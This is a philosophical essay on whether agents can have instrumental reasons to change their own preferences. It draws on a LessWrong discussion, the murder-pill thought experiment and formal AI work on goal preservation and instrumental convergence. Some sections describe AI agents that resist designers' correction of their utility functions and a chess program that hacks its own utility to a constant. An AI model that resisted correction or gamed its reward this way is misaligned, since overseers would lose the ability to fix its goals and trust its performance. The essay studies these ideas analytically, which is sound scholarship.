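# Can an agent have instrumental reasons to change its own preferences, and how does moral evaluation differ from instrumental evaluation?

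## Preferences, instrumental reasons and the dispute about changing what one wants

Philosophers of practical reason, who study how agents should decide what to do, disagree about whether an agent can have a good reason to change what she wants. A person has a motive to correct a false belief, because it will tend to make her fail at whatever she is trying to do. It is much less clear what could motivate her to correct a desire, especially if all her reasons have to come from things she already wants. Morality complicates the matter, because people also judge each other's desires as good or bad, and a desire that serves its owner very well can still be wicked.

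A short version of the dispute appears in the comments on Luke Muehlhauser's *What is Metaethics?*, posted in late April 2011 on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality. The post introduced metaethics, the branch of moral philosophy concerned with what moral language means, whether moral facts exist and whether moral judgements are objective. One commenter, whom others called Eugene, complained that theories equating morality with preference don't help a person decide what to prefer, and wanted something more objective.

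Tim Freeman, another commenter, replied that he could see a motive for changing one's beliefs, since false ones often get in the way of acting on one's preferences. He could see none for changing the preferences themselves: "obviously one would prefer not to do that." He then asked what you would do if you found an objective basis for saying what you should prefer, and it differed from what you do prefer.

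A commenter posting as Peterdjones agreed with Freeman that there is no instrumental motive for changing one's preferences, meaning no motive of the "it will help me achieve something" kind. But he argued that "never change them" follows only if usefulness is the ultimate way of evaluating things, and he thought morality was. He gave the example of designing better gas chambers, which is wrong however useful somebody finds it. Freeman returned to his question. He could think of only two answers, and he expected one to leave morality with no role and the other to make the disagreement one about words.

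### The terms

Another commenter offered a counterexample from life. After a raise paid for scuba diving, which goes much better for people in good shape, a strong preference for losing weight appeared and the taste for certain foods faded. The commenter took this to be a change of preferences. Freeman said he would call the new diet a plan, because if foods magically came to have different effects on the body, the diet would change again to keep supporting the diving. The two were using the word "preference" for different things, and the diver's case helps separate them.

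The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which an agent ranks X above Y. The diver has a preference when she ranks a Saturday at the reef above a Saturday on the sofa, not merely when she likes the sea. Her ranking is subjective, so it differs from the claim that reefs are better than sofas. It also guides what she chooses, which matters for the dispute about changing preferences.

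A preference can guide a choice without dictating it. Suppose the diver eats a cake she had sworn off. Some economists define preferences by choices, and on a strict version of that view, eating the cake means she preferred to eat it at that moment. The philosophers Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change* (2023), instead treat preferences as states of mind that cause choices when conditions are favourable. This subject requires something like their view, since otherwise every lapse of willpower would count as a change in what a person wants. Freeman, too, classed weakness of will as a failure to act purposefully and not as a preference. Otherwise he used the word very broadly, to cover everything that drives a person, including moral convictions. Peterdjones said that he had never meant to set preference against morality either.

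Suppose the diver wants to be underwater for its own sake. That is a final preference. Her preference for salad over chips is instrumental, because she has it only as a means to diving well. Strohmaier and Messerli call the two kinds fundamental and derived, and they describe how to tell them apart by repeatedly asking the person to justify what she prefers. An instrumental preference rests on another preference and a belief (she wants to dive, and believes that salad will help). Eventually she can only say that she likes one thing more than another, and that preference is final.

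The object of a preference does not reveal whether someone prefers it for its own sake or as a means to something else. Somebody else might dive in order to keep fit. Strohmaier and Messerli give the example of two believers, one of whom obeys God in order to do good while the other does good in order to obey God. A preference can also be of both kinds. For example, a citizen can prefer democracy for itself and also because she thinks it curbs corruption.

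The object of a preference is the state of affairs that the preference is for. For the diver, it is being down at the reef, which is different from having the preference and from the contentment she feels when she surfaces. These usually occur together, but if a very good simulator convinced her that she had been diving, she would feel satisfied even though she had not been at the reef. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses much the same distinction to separate two views of welfare. On one, a person does well when her wishes are satisfied, and on the other, when she is in a state such as happiness or satisfaction. The distinction matters for what follows because a diver who lost all interest in the sea and was happy on the sofa would gain satisfaction without diving.

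An instrumental reason is a reason to do something because it helps bring about what the agent already prefers. The diver has an instrumental reason to go running on Tuesday. If on Monday night she stopped wanting to dive, she would no longer have an instrumental reason to run, unless running also served something else she wanted.

Decision theory turns this idea into arithmetic. On what MacIntosh (1992), in *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality*, calls the received theory of practical rationality, a rational choice maximizes the agent's expected utility. Utility here is a number for how much she wants an outcome, and the expected utility of an act is the average over its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Strohmaier and Messerli work through the case of someone deciding whether to apply to a university. They give a utility of 20 to making the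 effort and getting in, −10 to making the effort and being turned down, and 0 to not bothering. If the chance of admission is 0.4, applying comes out at

0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × (−10) = 2,

which is more than 0, so she should apply. The numbers for the outcomes stand for what she wants in the end. Her preference for applying over not applying follows from those numbers plus the probability.

### Kinds of preference change

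If the applicant learns that her chance of admission is really 0.3, the expected value of applying becomes 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × (−10) = −1, and she should stay at home. Her instrumental preference for applying has reversed because of new information, although she wants the place as much as before. The scuba diver's change of diet was of the same kind, and nobody in the LessWrong thread objected to it.

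Final preferences can also change without anyone choosing the change. Strohmaier and Messerli imagine an outgoing person who gets a letter with news of a death and loses all taste for company. Information set off the change, as it did for the applicant. But the applicant's news gave her a reason to stay at home, given what she wanted, while the letter changed what its reader wanted without giving her any such reason to avoid parties. Gentler causes are common, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists habit, parental influence and imitation of other people among those researchers have proposed.

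Some economists doubt that final preferences ever change in this way. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that everyone has the same stable basic preferences and that apparent changes of taste come from changed circumstances. In their model, the heroin user has always wanted euphoria, and each dose makes future euphoria harder to produce. The follower of fashion wants social distinction, which last decade's shoulder pads no longer confer. Freeman similarly explains the diver's diet by identifying a stable underlying want and treating the rest as strategy. This approach works well for the diet but is less convincing as a general doctrine because, as Strohmaier and Messerli point out, being able to build a stable-preference model of some behaviour does not show that the model is right. To explain the bereaved partygoer this way, one would have to invent a hidden commodity that parties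 used to supply and now don't, and there is little reason to do so except to save the theory.

The remaining case is the deliberate alteration of a final preference. The diver might decide to stop wanting to dive and see a hypnotist about it. In a milder case from the thread, someone who likes chocolate ice cream best cultivates a liking for vanilla because it is slightly healthier. A more extreme case is the "murder pill", which would make a person opposed to killing want to kill. The dispute between Freeman and Peterdjones concerns these deliberate changes. Only in these cases does the agent change her own final preferences, so only here does it make sense to ask what reason she has for doing it.

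The line between chosen and unchosen change is a little blurry. If the diver takes a job in the mountains knowing that she will lose interest in the sea, she has not exactly set out to change what she wants, but she has let it happen, and one can reasonably ask her why.

The ice cream case also shows that Freeman's claim needs careful stating, because a person can have an ordinary instrumental motive for changing a taste if the change serves another preference that stays the same, here the one for good health. Freeman's claim is more plausible for the preferences a person cares about most, or for all of them taken together, because it is harder to find another preference that the change would serve.

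### The contrast with beliefs

Suppose the diver believes that her air tank is full when it is half empty. Whatever she hopes to get out of the dive, she will do better if she reads the gauge. The motive for correcting beliefs is dependable because nearly any aim supplies it. But Freeman was right to say only that false beliefs "often" get in the way, because a nervous diver who wrongly thinks there are no sharks nearby may enjoy the dive much more than a well-informed one.

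Changing a final preference has no such general support. If the diver replaces her wish to dive with a wish to ski, she will probably ski more. But when she makes the change, she does not yet want to ski, and the change does not help her dive.

Beliefs and preferences also seem to differ in what would count as a mistake. The diver can learn from the gauge that she is wrong about the tank. Peterdjones thought preferences could be criticised in a similar way. He wrote that holding a preference strongly does not mean that one should hold it, just as holding a belief fervently does not make it true. Freeman replied that we can test the beliefs that matter by experiment, and asked how anyone could find out whether a preference deserved to be strongly held. Peterdjones had a fair point about fervour, but the comparison with beliefs doesn't by itself provide a way to test preferences, and without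 one it is hard to say what correcting a preference would involve.

### May, has reason to, must not

Someone considering changing a final preference could be asking whether she may change it, whether she has any reason to, or whether she is required to keep it. The thread does not consistently distinguish these questions, which can have different answers.

The diver likes yellow fins better than blue ones and has no reason to reverse this preference, but that doesn't oblige her to keep it. Lacking a reason to change is different from having a reason not to, so "there is no motive for changing one's preferences" does not by itself imply "never change them". The inference needs at least two more claims. The first is that instrumental reasons are the only reasons, which Peterdjones rejected. The second is that the change would leave the agent worse off in some way, which gives her a reason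 to avoid it. Peterdjones passed over this second claim, but Freeman had in effect already made it when he said that one would obviously prefer not to change. It is the stronger part of his position. Even so, a reason against doing something is not a prohibition as long as other reasons might outweigh it.

"May" is also ambiguous, since what is rationally permissible could differ from what is morally permissible. Perhaps a person could take the murder pill without breaking any rule of rationality, but she would still be doing something terrible. Conversely, a cruel man might be morally required to become kinder even though kindness would get him nothing he now wants.

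Both commenters assumed that there is no instrumental motive for changing one's preferences, and Peterdjones may have conceded too much here. Nineteen years earlier, MacIntosh had argued that when an agent's preferences affect how other agents choose, she can sometimes get more of what she wants by coming to want something else.

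## The argument that giving up a preference works against it

Freeman thought it obvious that people would prefer not to change their preferences, and he didn't spell out why. Other writers had already done so, mostly because they worried about advanced artificial intelligence and wanted to know whether a machine able to rewrite its own goals would actually do it. They concluded that it normally wouldn't. Their argument applies to people too, and with its assumptions written out it goes like this:

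1. When an agent chooses, she judges her options by the preferences she has at that moment.
2. What she does later will depend on the preferences she has later.
3. So if she loses a final preference, she will do less to bring about its object, and the object becomes less likely.
4. Having the preference affects what she cares about only through what it leads her to do.
5. So she has no instrumental reason to get rid of the preference, and she has an instrumental reason to keep it.

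On Monday, when the diver decides whether to see a hypnotist, she still wants to dive. By Saturday, hypnosis would have removed that wish, and she would stay at home. Keeping the appointment would mean less diving, so she has no reason to keep it unless hypnosis would help her diving in some other way. Her later contentment at home doesn't count, because what she wants on Monday is to dive. This argument applies only when she is choosing. After hypnosis, she no longer has the wish that counted against going, and whether she is then being irrational is a harder question.

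Premise 3 holds only for preferences that the agent can act on. A football fan may want a team on the other side of the world to win, although nothing he does will affect the score. If he stopped caring, the team would do no worse. He therefore has no instrumental reason either to drop the preference or to keep it.

### The murder pill

The usual illustration is the murder pill, which would make whoever took it enjoy murder. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter on AI for the collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*, wrote that he would not knowingly take such a pill, because he currently didn't want people to die. He was answering readers who assumed that any AI with access to its own code would remove whatever constraints its makers had put there. He argued that being able to change a motive doesn't give an AI a reason to do so.

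Later versions give the pill to Gandhi. In Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default*, Gandhi predicts that the pill would make him want to kill people and that more people would die as a result. He opposes those deaths now, so he refuses. In a version by the LessWrong user erratio, the pill makes murder seem acceptable but leaves Gandhi's other values alone. He refuses because he doesn't want his future self to do things his present self objects to.

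The difference matters when someone tries to bargain with Gandhi. Suppose the pill would lead him to kill two people before anybody stopped him, and the man offering it will kill fifty if Gandhi refuses. If Gandhi wants fewer murders, he should take the pill. But if he wants never to commit murder himself, he should refuse, because saving fifty lives doesn't help satisfy that preference.

The story is also appealing partly because Gandhi is right to refuse, but the argument doesn't depend on that. A contented murderer who is offered a pill that would make him gentle has the same reason to refuse it, because he wants to commit murders and would commit fewer after taking it. Anyone who approves of Gandhi's refusal and deplores the murderer's is judging the two men's preferences by something other than their usefulness to the men themselves, as Peterdjones thought we should.

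### From a thought experiment to a prediction

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) used the idea to predict that almost any sufficiently advanced machine would try to protect its utility function, whatever its goals. In a talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he explained that "the best way to maximize your utility is to maximize your utility". A system that replaced its utility function would go on to maximize a different utility, which is not its current goal.

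His example is a system that loves books until a mutation, or a suggestion from a malicious arsonist, gives it the goal of burning them. This is worse than losing interest in the library, because the system now works against what it used to want. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds a milder case, in which a robot that plays chess would resist an attempt to make it value checkers as well, since it would then play less chess. So the argument also gives an agent some reason to avoid acquiring new final preferences, at least when they would take time or money from the old ones, as golf might for the diver.

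Omohundro also explained why a self-improving system would be so careful to preserve its goals. Finding a faster way to compute improves everything it does from then on, but if it slightly corrupts its goals in the process, everything it does afterward will be worse, judged by its current goals. It therefore has good reason to work out exactly what its goals are before it changes anything.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called this goal "goal-content integrity". An agent is more likely to act to achieve its present final goals if it still has them in the future, so he concluded that it has a reason now to prevent changes to them. He restricted the claim to final goals because an intelligent agent will constantly change its subgoals as it learns. The scuba diver's new diet is an example of such a change. He and Omohundro allowed exceptions, including cases where others can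 see what an agent wants and respond to it.

Bostrom also thought that keeping one's goals was in a sense more fundamental than staying alive. A program that can copy itself may not need any particular copy to keep running, as long as something with the same goals does. Likewise, a conservationist protecting a forest can retire or die without much loss to the forest if she has trained an equally devoted successor. So an agent with a preference has reason to make sure that someone will be able and willing to pursue what she prefers. The best candidate is usually her future self, which is why she should keep her preferences, but she loses less by giving them up if other people would do the work anyway.

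Even if an agent has a reason to protect her preferences, that reason may be weak. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow warns against concluding that it is rational to pursue something just because it would be useful to have. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he isn't trying to become one because it would take time and he might fail. To know what an agent should do about a threatened preference, we need to know how much losing it would hinder her in achieving her ends.

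### What losing a wish costs

Suppose a woman wants trees planted. She has ten free days and will plant ten trees on each of them. Someone offers her a pill that ends the wish overnight, and if she takes it she will spend the ten days in a deckchair. If she keeps the wish, she gets

10 × 10 = 100 trees,

and if she takes the pill she gets none. Measured in trees, which is how she measures things when she makes the choice, the pill costs 100.

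Now suppose that the pill comes with a gift of trees, planted by somebody else. Taking it results in more trees only if the gift is larger than 100. If the gift is 150, she ends up 50 trees ahead and should take the pill. If it is exactly 100, she has no reason to prefer either option. The threshold depends on how many trees would be lost by taking the pill. On the fourth morning, only 70 trees are still at stake. If a neighbour would plant six a day in her place, taking the pill at the start would mean only 40 fewer trees.

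The same arithmetic limits how much planting she should give up to protect the wish. If there is a one-in-five chance that her brother-in-law will talk her out of it on the first morning, the expected loss is 0.2 × 100 = 20 trees, so it is worth giving up at most two days' planting to avoid him.

Freeman's remark that one would obviously prefer not to change one's preferences is therefore true only when other things are equal. When the gift is 150 trees, the woman has an instrumental reason to stop wanting trees planted, so the argument fails at premise 4. Her wish now affects the number of trees in two ways, by getting her out of the deckchair and by making her lose the gift.

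### Three ways of valuing the future

Omohundro gave his argument in words, and Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) stated it mathematically in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* to find out where it fails.

At each step in the model, an agent acts and then receives an observation from its environment. A utility function gives the step a score between 0 and 1, based on everything that has happened so far. The agent adds up the scores, multiplying each by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay, so that earlier scores count more. This is a standard model, except that each action has two parts. One part does something in the world, such as moving a knight in chess, and the other selects the utility function that the agent will have at the next step. The agent can select the one it already has, which leaves its preferences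 unchanged.

Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent can select any utility function at any step, without penalty. No real agent has that much control over itself. They exaggerate deliberately, because if an agent with unlimited power to change itself would make no harmful changes, they can expect the same of one with less power.

Let u₁ be the agent's initial utility function, u₂ its utility function at the next step, and so on. Let h₁, h₂ and h₃ be the records of actions and observations up to each step, excluding any changes the agent has made to itself. E is the expected value. The agent could value its first action in three ways.

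It could score each part of the future with the utility function that it will have by then:

E_same [ u₂(h₁) + γ·u₃(h₂) + γ²·u₄(h₃) + … ]

Everitt and colleagues call this agent hedonistic, because it wants its later selves to be pleased, no matter with what.

It could use its present utility function throughout, but predict its own behaviour as though the change had never happened:

E_same [ u₁(h₁) + γ·u₁(h₂) + γ²·u₁(h₃) + … ]

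They call this agent ignorant.

Or it could use its present utility function and predict that its later actions will follow whatever it has turned itself into:

E_actual [ u₁(h₁) + γ·u₁(h₂) + γ²·u₁(h₃) + … ]

This agent is realistic. The label on E shows which policy, or rule for choosing actions, the agent uses to predict its own actions. "Same" means it assumes it will keep following its present policy, and "actual" means it uses the policy it will really have.

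The tree planter shows how much the choice matters. Offer her a different pill, one that will make her completely satisfied whatever happens. On her present scale, a day with ten new trees scores 0.5 and a day with none scores 0. After the pill every day would score 1, and she would stay in the deckchair. Ignoring the discount, the totals over ten days are:

| How she values the future | Keeping the wish | Taking the pill |
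|---|---|---|
| By future utility | 5 | 10 |
| By current utility, ignoring the change | 5 | 5 |
| By current utility, foreseeing the change | 5 | 0 |

Only the planter who uses her current utility and foresees the change has a reason to refuse.

### What the theorems prove

Theorem 14 shows that an optimal policy for a hedonistic agent is to adopt a utility function that gives every possible outcome the top score of 1. No step can score more than 1, so no plan can be worth more than 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), and the agent gets exactly this total by making the switch.

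Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a program that plays chess through a text interface. Its designer wants it to look for good moves, but it finds a bug that lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with the constant 1. After that, its utility can fall only if someone changes the function back.

An agent who cares only about being satisfied can have a strong instrumental reason to change what she wants, since lowering her standards may be much easier than meeting them. The argument against changing works only for agents who want the thing itself rather than the satisfaction of getting it. Omohundro made a similar point about a chess robot with an internal counter for games won. If its goal is to make the counter as high as possible, it can raise the number directly without playing chess, whereas a goal about what happens in the world doesn't have this weakness.

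Theorem 15 shows that an ignorant agent gives the same value to two plans that differ only in what the agent turns itself into at one step, because it expects to carry on as before in either case. It is therefore indifferent to changing its goals and may ruin them by accident. People make the same mistake when they try an addictive drug, assuming they will want the same things afterwards.

Theorem 16 formalizes Omohundro's claim. If a realistic agent's first policy is the best by the standard of u₁, then whatever changes the agent makes to itself, every later version will choose actions that are as good by u₁ as those the original would have chosen in the same position.

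The proof is by induction. Suppose that all versions of the agent so far have chosen well by u₁, and that the current one is considering a successor that would act badly after some possible observation. Because the agent gives every possible observation a probability above zero, this bad behaviour makes the successor's expected score strictly lower than that of staying the same. An agent that chooses well by u₁ won't select that successor, so the next version will also choose well. The same reasoning applies to each later version.

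The theorem adds to the informal argument by showing what follows from premises 1 and 2. But it can't persuade someone who doubts that a rational person must judge the future by her present preferences alone, because both premises are built into the definition of a realistic agent. Everitt and colleagues themselves call it nearly a tautology that realistic agents perform well by u₁, since u₁ is what they maximize.

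Theorem 16 also allows changes that do no harm. The planter could exchange her wish for trees for a wish to please an aunt who loves trees, provided that this led her to plant just as many. She would lose her old final preference, but it would be satisfied just as well, so she has no instrumental reason for or against the exchange. The guarantee also covers only situations that the agent will actually get into, so a later version of the agent might be disposed to act badly in circumstances that never arise.

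Everitt and colleagues don't treat this kind of stability as a pure benefit either. If the designers gave the agent the wrong utility function and later try to correct it, a realistic agent will resist, just as the contented murderer refuses to become gentle. And if an agent learns what to value by a process that alters its utility function, it will want to turn itself into an agent that no longer learns. This result is uncomfortable for anyone who hopes her own values will keep developing.

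### Hibbard's earlier theorem

Hibbard (2012) had already proved something similar in *Model-based Utility Functions*. At each step, his agent chooses both an action and the policy it will follow next, and Proposition 4 shows that it always keeps its present policy. He assumed a constant discount rate, an environment that can neither read nor alter the agent's program, and an agent that changes its policy only for a strict improvement.

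He argued by contradiction. If switching to a new policy were strictly better, there would have to be some later situation in which the new policy did strictly better than the old one. But the old policy, by definition, chooses the best available combination of action and next policy in every situation, so the new policy cannot do better in any of them.

Hibbard's proof depends on the assumption that an agent changes itself only for a strict improvement. He defended this by asking why an agent would go to the trouble of changing itself for no gain, which is reasonable if changing takes effort. But he thereby settled ties in favour of staying the same before the proof began. His proposition therefore can't show that an agent loses anything by changing a preference when nothing is at stake, like the diver's preference for yellow fins. Everitt and colleagues dropped the assumption. They point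 out that Hibbard had shown only that there is an optimal policy that doesn't modify itself, which is also true of ignorant agents. They had shown that every optimal policy of a realistic agent makes only harmless changes.

Hibbard also noticed that his result might seem to imply that an agent never improves its beliefs, since it never changes its policy. He answered that an agent has to judge a new way of predicting by whether it best fits past observations, because looking forward would mean relying on the old way of predicting. But he thought it right to judge a new utility function by looking forward and asking how well things would go according to the present one.

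This resembles the contrast between the diver's belief about her air tank and her wish to dive. Her past observations can count against the belief, but in Hibbard's model no past event can count against a utility function. Because Hibbard designed the model that way, it illustrates the contrast between beliefs and preferences clearly but is not much evidence for it.

### An environment that doesn't react

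The theorems of Everitt and colleagues rest on what they call Assumption 8, which has two parts. The first concerns the agent's beliefs. Write ρ for the probability that the agent gives to its next observation. Then

ρ(next observation | history, including changes to itself) = ρ(next observation | history, leaving them out).

What happens next can depend on the agent's past actions, but not on the preferences it has acquired. The other part is that the agent's utility depends on events in the world and not on the mere fact that it has changed itself, so it has no preferences about its own preferences.

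Everitt and colleagues describe the part about beliefs as mainly technical, and reasonable if nothing outside the agent can access its internals. But whether anyone can have an instrumental reason to change what she wants depends on it. It is premise 4 in mathematical form, and it excludes the kind of case in which the planter should take the pill.

The gift of 150 trees shows this. If the donor gives it to anyone who swallows the pill, the planter can take the pill, keep her wish, collect the 150 trees and plant her own 100 as well. She can do this because the model treats an action in the world and a change of utility function as separate choices, which the agent can combine however it likes. If the donor gives it only to people who have really stopped wanting trees, the outcome depends on what she wants, which Assumption 8 doesn't allow. So the model can represent a pill that comes with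 no gift, or a gift that she can have without changing, but not a gift that she gets only by changing.

Everitt and colleagues use the assumption early in their proof, to show that some optimal policy never changes the agent. They take the best plan for acting in the world and have the agent follow it without changing its utility function. The agent loses nothing by this, because the world responds only to its actions. With the careful donor around, however, every plan that keeps the wish for trees may do worse than one that gives it up.

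A chess program on an isolated computer may well satisfy Assumption 8, but people usually don't. Employers, friends and enemies make an effort to find out what a person wants and treat her accordingly, which is how MacIntosh's cases arise. So the theorems support premise 5 for an agent when others can't tell, or don't care, what it wants, but they don't show how often people are in that position.

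### Drawing desires at random

Omohundro and Bostrom claimed that a very wide range of agents would protect their goals. Gallow tested the claim by asking what we should expect an agent he calls Sia to do if we know nothing about what she wants.

Gallow assigns every way the world might turn out a random number for how well it would satisfy Sia's desires. The numbers are independent of one another and have the same expected value, and each is as likely to fall a given distance above that value as below it. He assumes Sia is perfectly rational and asks which choice her desires are likely to favour in a particular decision. He proves that in a single choice between two options, random desires are as likely to favour one as the other, so any tendency to preserve desires has to come from decisions with more than one stage.

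His example has two stages. Sia first decides whether to keep her desires or change them, and then chooses between two prizes, a and b. If she changes her desires, she will choose a. Suppose at first that she cares only about the prize. Half the time she already prefers a, so changing makes no difference. The other half of the time she prefers b, and if she changes, she won't get the prize she wants. So keeping her desires is sometimes better and never worse.

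Gallow then lets her care about the change as well, which Assumption 8 would forbid. She now compares three outcomes, which are keeping her desires and getting a, keeping them and getting b, and changing them and getting a. If she keeps her desires, she will choose whichever prize she likes better, so keeping is worth the higher of two random numbers, while changing is worth a single random number. She is therefore more than 50% likely to keep her desires. If all the numbers come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest, so she keeps her desires two times out of three with two prizes, and ten times out of eleven with ten.

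If Sia keeps her desires, she can still pick whatever suits her at the second stage, whereas changing them in effect makes that choice in advance. This reason involves no special attachment to her desires, and Gallow finds that it also makes her tend to favour choices that leave her with more choices later.

He considers desire preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list of things that nearly any agent would pursue. The list also includes survival, self-improvement, better technology and more resources, but he found no such bias towards those. He showed that Sia is more likely to keep her desires in this decision, and he expects the same mechanism to operate in many others, but he could not say how common such decisions are. He also assumed random desires for the sake of argument. People don't get their desires at random, and someone brought up to value open-mindedness may like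 the idea of coming to want new things.

It is also easy to construct a decision in which giving up a preference helps satisfy it. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia wants only to press the left of two buttons as many times as possible. Pressing it will make her want only to press the right one, and pressing the right one will make her want only to press the left. To keep her present desire, she would have to never press the left button. If she lets the desire change, she presses left, then right, then left again, and gets what she originally wanted on every other turn. No one watches her or rewards her for the change, which results from the act she wants to perform.

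## Whether it is irrational to abandon an end

The woman who wants trees planted has a reason to refuse the pill that would end her wish, because taking it would mean 100 fewer trees. Suppose she takes it anyway, though nobody has tricked her or offered her a gift, and spends the ten days in her deckchair without regret. It is hard to find a moment at which she was irrational, even though most people would call what she did irrational.

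Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that there is no such moment. Until she swallows the pill, she wants trees and may have done everything that this wish requires. Afterwards she plants nothing, but she no longer wants trees, so she isn't neglecting any end she has. Instrumental rationality requires people to take the means to the ends they have, and on this view she has always done that.

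One of their own examples is Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it. On Monday night she considers whether to keep this goal and decides to drop it. On Tuesday a friend offers her cake and she says no. No one was offering her cake when she dropped the goal, and by the time she refused some, eating it was no longer her goal.

Southan and colleagues deny only that instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. They accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and that an agent can rationally keep one for that reason. They also don't predict that agents will drop their goals. But their view is still a problem for the instrumental convergence thesis, Omohundro and Bostrom's claim that rational agents with almost any final goals would pursue some of the same means. If an agent can drop its goal without being irrational, we can't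 infer that it will keep the goal just because it is rational.

### Rational means and rational ends

Southan and colleagues distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to an end, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for reasons. A man who wants every edition of a railway timetable and haggles cleverly for them is means-rational, but he is ends-rational only if he has good reasons to want them.

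The convergence thesis has to rely on means-rationality alone, because it is supposed to hold for agents whatever their ends. Its supporters usually believe that a very intelligent agent could have almost any final goal, so they can't assume that it chose its goal for good reasons. Even ends-rationality wouldn't guarantee that an agent keeps its ends. Someone who valued consistency for its own sake might decide on reflection that consistency doesn't matter in itself, and stop valuing it.

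This rules out several familiar explanations of why people hold on to their ends. Gandhi might refuse the murder pill because he believes murder is wrong and would still be wrong if he came to like it. That is a good reason, but it depends on a moral belief that other agents may not have. A person might also keep an end because they would be worse off without it. If having consistent values made life go better for the last human on earth, giving up that goal would be a mistake, but it would be a mistake about well-being, which an agent without well-being couldn't make. A machine whose code prevents it from changing its goals will also keep them, but not because it is rational.

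### Marian's wall

Ronya drops her goal simply by deciding to, but many changes take more than a decision. A diver who books a hypnotist for Thursday to remove her desire to dive still wants to dive until then, so for several days she has an end while arranging to lose it.

Southan and colleagues discuss a case of this kind. Marian's goal is to paint a certain wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal and never finish the wall. She knows this, and she doesn't press the button.

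According to the delay objection, Marian is irrational on the first day, when she decides not to press the button. She still has the goal then, and keeping it is a necessary means to a blue wall, assuming that nobody else will finish the job. Means-irrationality is knowingly passing up a necessary means to an end one has, so her decision is irrational even though she does nothing irrational on the second day.

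They agree that it would normally be irrational for Marian to make sure today that she will lack something she needs tomorrow, for example by giving away her brushes. But they reply that this doesn't apply when what she will lack is the goal itself. If she abandons a goal, she no longer has it by the time she fails to achieve it, so abandoning it never makes her fail at a goal she still has.

This reply wrongly treats irrationality as a kind of failure, because people can be irrational without failing. If Marian can't be bothered to buy paint but a neighbour happens to leave six tins on her doorstep, she gets her blue wall even though she was irrational. She can also fail without being irrational, for instance if the paint shop burns down.

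The example of a will makes the difficulty clearer. A man wants his niece to have his house and knows that she will get it only if he signs the will on his desk, but he doesn't sign it. By the time the house goes to somebody else, he is dead and has no goals, so he too never fails at a goal he still has. Yet he is clearly means-irrational. Southan and colleagues could answer that their exception covers only giving up the goal itself, whereas he neglected to sign the will. But their reason for the exception applies equally to him. Without that reason, it is unclear why having the goal should be the one necessary means that an agent may give up.

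Or suppose that Marian can take one of two pills on the first night. One will make her sleep through the second day, and the other will make her stop caring about the wall. On their account, it would be irrational to take the first pill but not the second. But when she chooses, she wants a blue wall, and the two pills are equally bad for getting one.

An analogy gives the exception some support. A tennis club can require its members to pay dues while leaving them free to resign. Perhaps the requirement to take the means is similar, and binds people while they have an end but doesn't oblige them to keep it. The cases differ, though, because a member who resigns need not care whether the club gets its money, while Marian, at the button, does care whether the wall ends up blue.

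One could also question the step from "she was never irrational at any moment" to "she was not irrational". Andreou (2023) discusses the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum's idea that a person can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it. Suppose the diver needs to be fit by summer. Skipping a single run makes no noticeable difference, so there may be no particular Tuesday on which it is irrational to stay in, but if she skips every run, she has plainly been irrational over the spring. If Tenenbaum is right, Marian could have been irrational without an irrational moment. The diver's case doesn't show that she was, though, because the diver has her goal all spring, whereas Marian has hers on only one of the two days. The delay objection is a better argument against Marian because it identifies a moment when she has the goal and acts against it.

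### Counting failures

Critics who think of goals as utility functions asked how the agent is supposed to value the future. She could judge all of it by her current values, as the agents Everitt and colleagues call "realistic" do, or judge each moment by the values she will have then, as the agents they call "hedonistic" do.

Suppose a day scores 1 if Marian acts according to the relevant values and 0 if she doesn't. By today's values, pressing the button is worth 1 + 1 = 2 and not pressing is worth 1 + 0 = 1, so she should press. By each moment's values, both options are worth 2, provided that if she doesn't press, she wants to go to the cinema on the second day and goes. But if there is a one-in-ten chance that rain will stop her painting on the second day, pressing is worth 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 by each moment's values and not pressing is still worth 2, so she should give up the goal.

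Southan and colleagues claim that an agent may change its goal but needn't, which fits neither way of valuing the future. An agent that judges the future by its current values has to keep its goal, other things being equal, while one that judges each moment by the values it holds at that moment ought to change its goal whenever it can find one that is easier to satisfy.

Critics also suggested that the argument works only for an extremely short-sighted agent. A machine that looks one step ahead will be indifferent between two actions that each produce 10 paperclips, even if one of them also makes it want to bake cakes from then on. If it looks two steps ahead and could make another 10 paperclips at the second step, it will prefer the action that leaves its goal unchanged, because that leads to 20 paperclips instead of 10.

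Southan rejected both diagnoses. He said that the argument is not about any particular utility function, and that abandoning a goal leaves nothing dissatisfied, even if it satisfies nothing. One critic had counted no failures if Ronya keeps her goal and one if she drops it and then refuses the cake. Southan counted none in either case, because on Tuesday she fails only by the standard of a goal she no longer has.

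That way of counting would be a poor guide to choosing. Marian risks a failure if she keeps her goal and it rains, and risks none if she gives the goal up, so someone who wanted only to avoid such failures would do best to have no goals. Southan and colleagues use it only to describe what instrumental rationality prohibits, not to guide choice. But Marian still has to decide whether to press. If her wish for a blue wall bears on the decision at all, it favours pressing, and they need to explain why she may ignore it here but not at the paint shop.

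Southan did suggest an explanation. An agent could look ahead with her current goal in mind and still regard its failure as irrelevant in any future where she no longer has it. Some wants are like this. On Monday the diver plans to have curry on Friday, but neither on Monday nor on Friday would she think it a loss to go without curry if she had gone off it by Friday. Ronya's goal may be similar, which would explain why dropping it seems so harmless. But the man with the unsigned will wants his niece to have the house even if he is no longer around to want it, and Gandhi wants people to be safe from him even if he stops caring about their safety. So this explanation helps with only some ends, and it can't support a general permission to drop any end.

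### Two readings of the requirement

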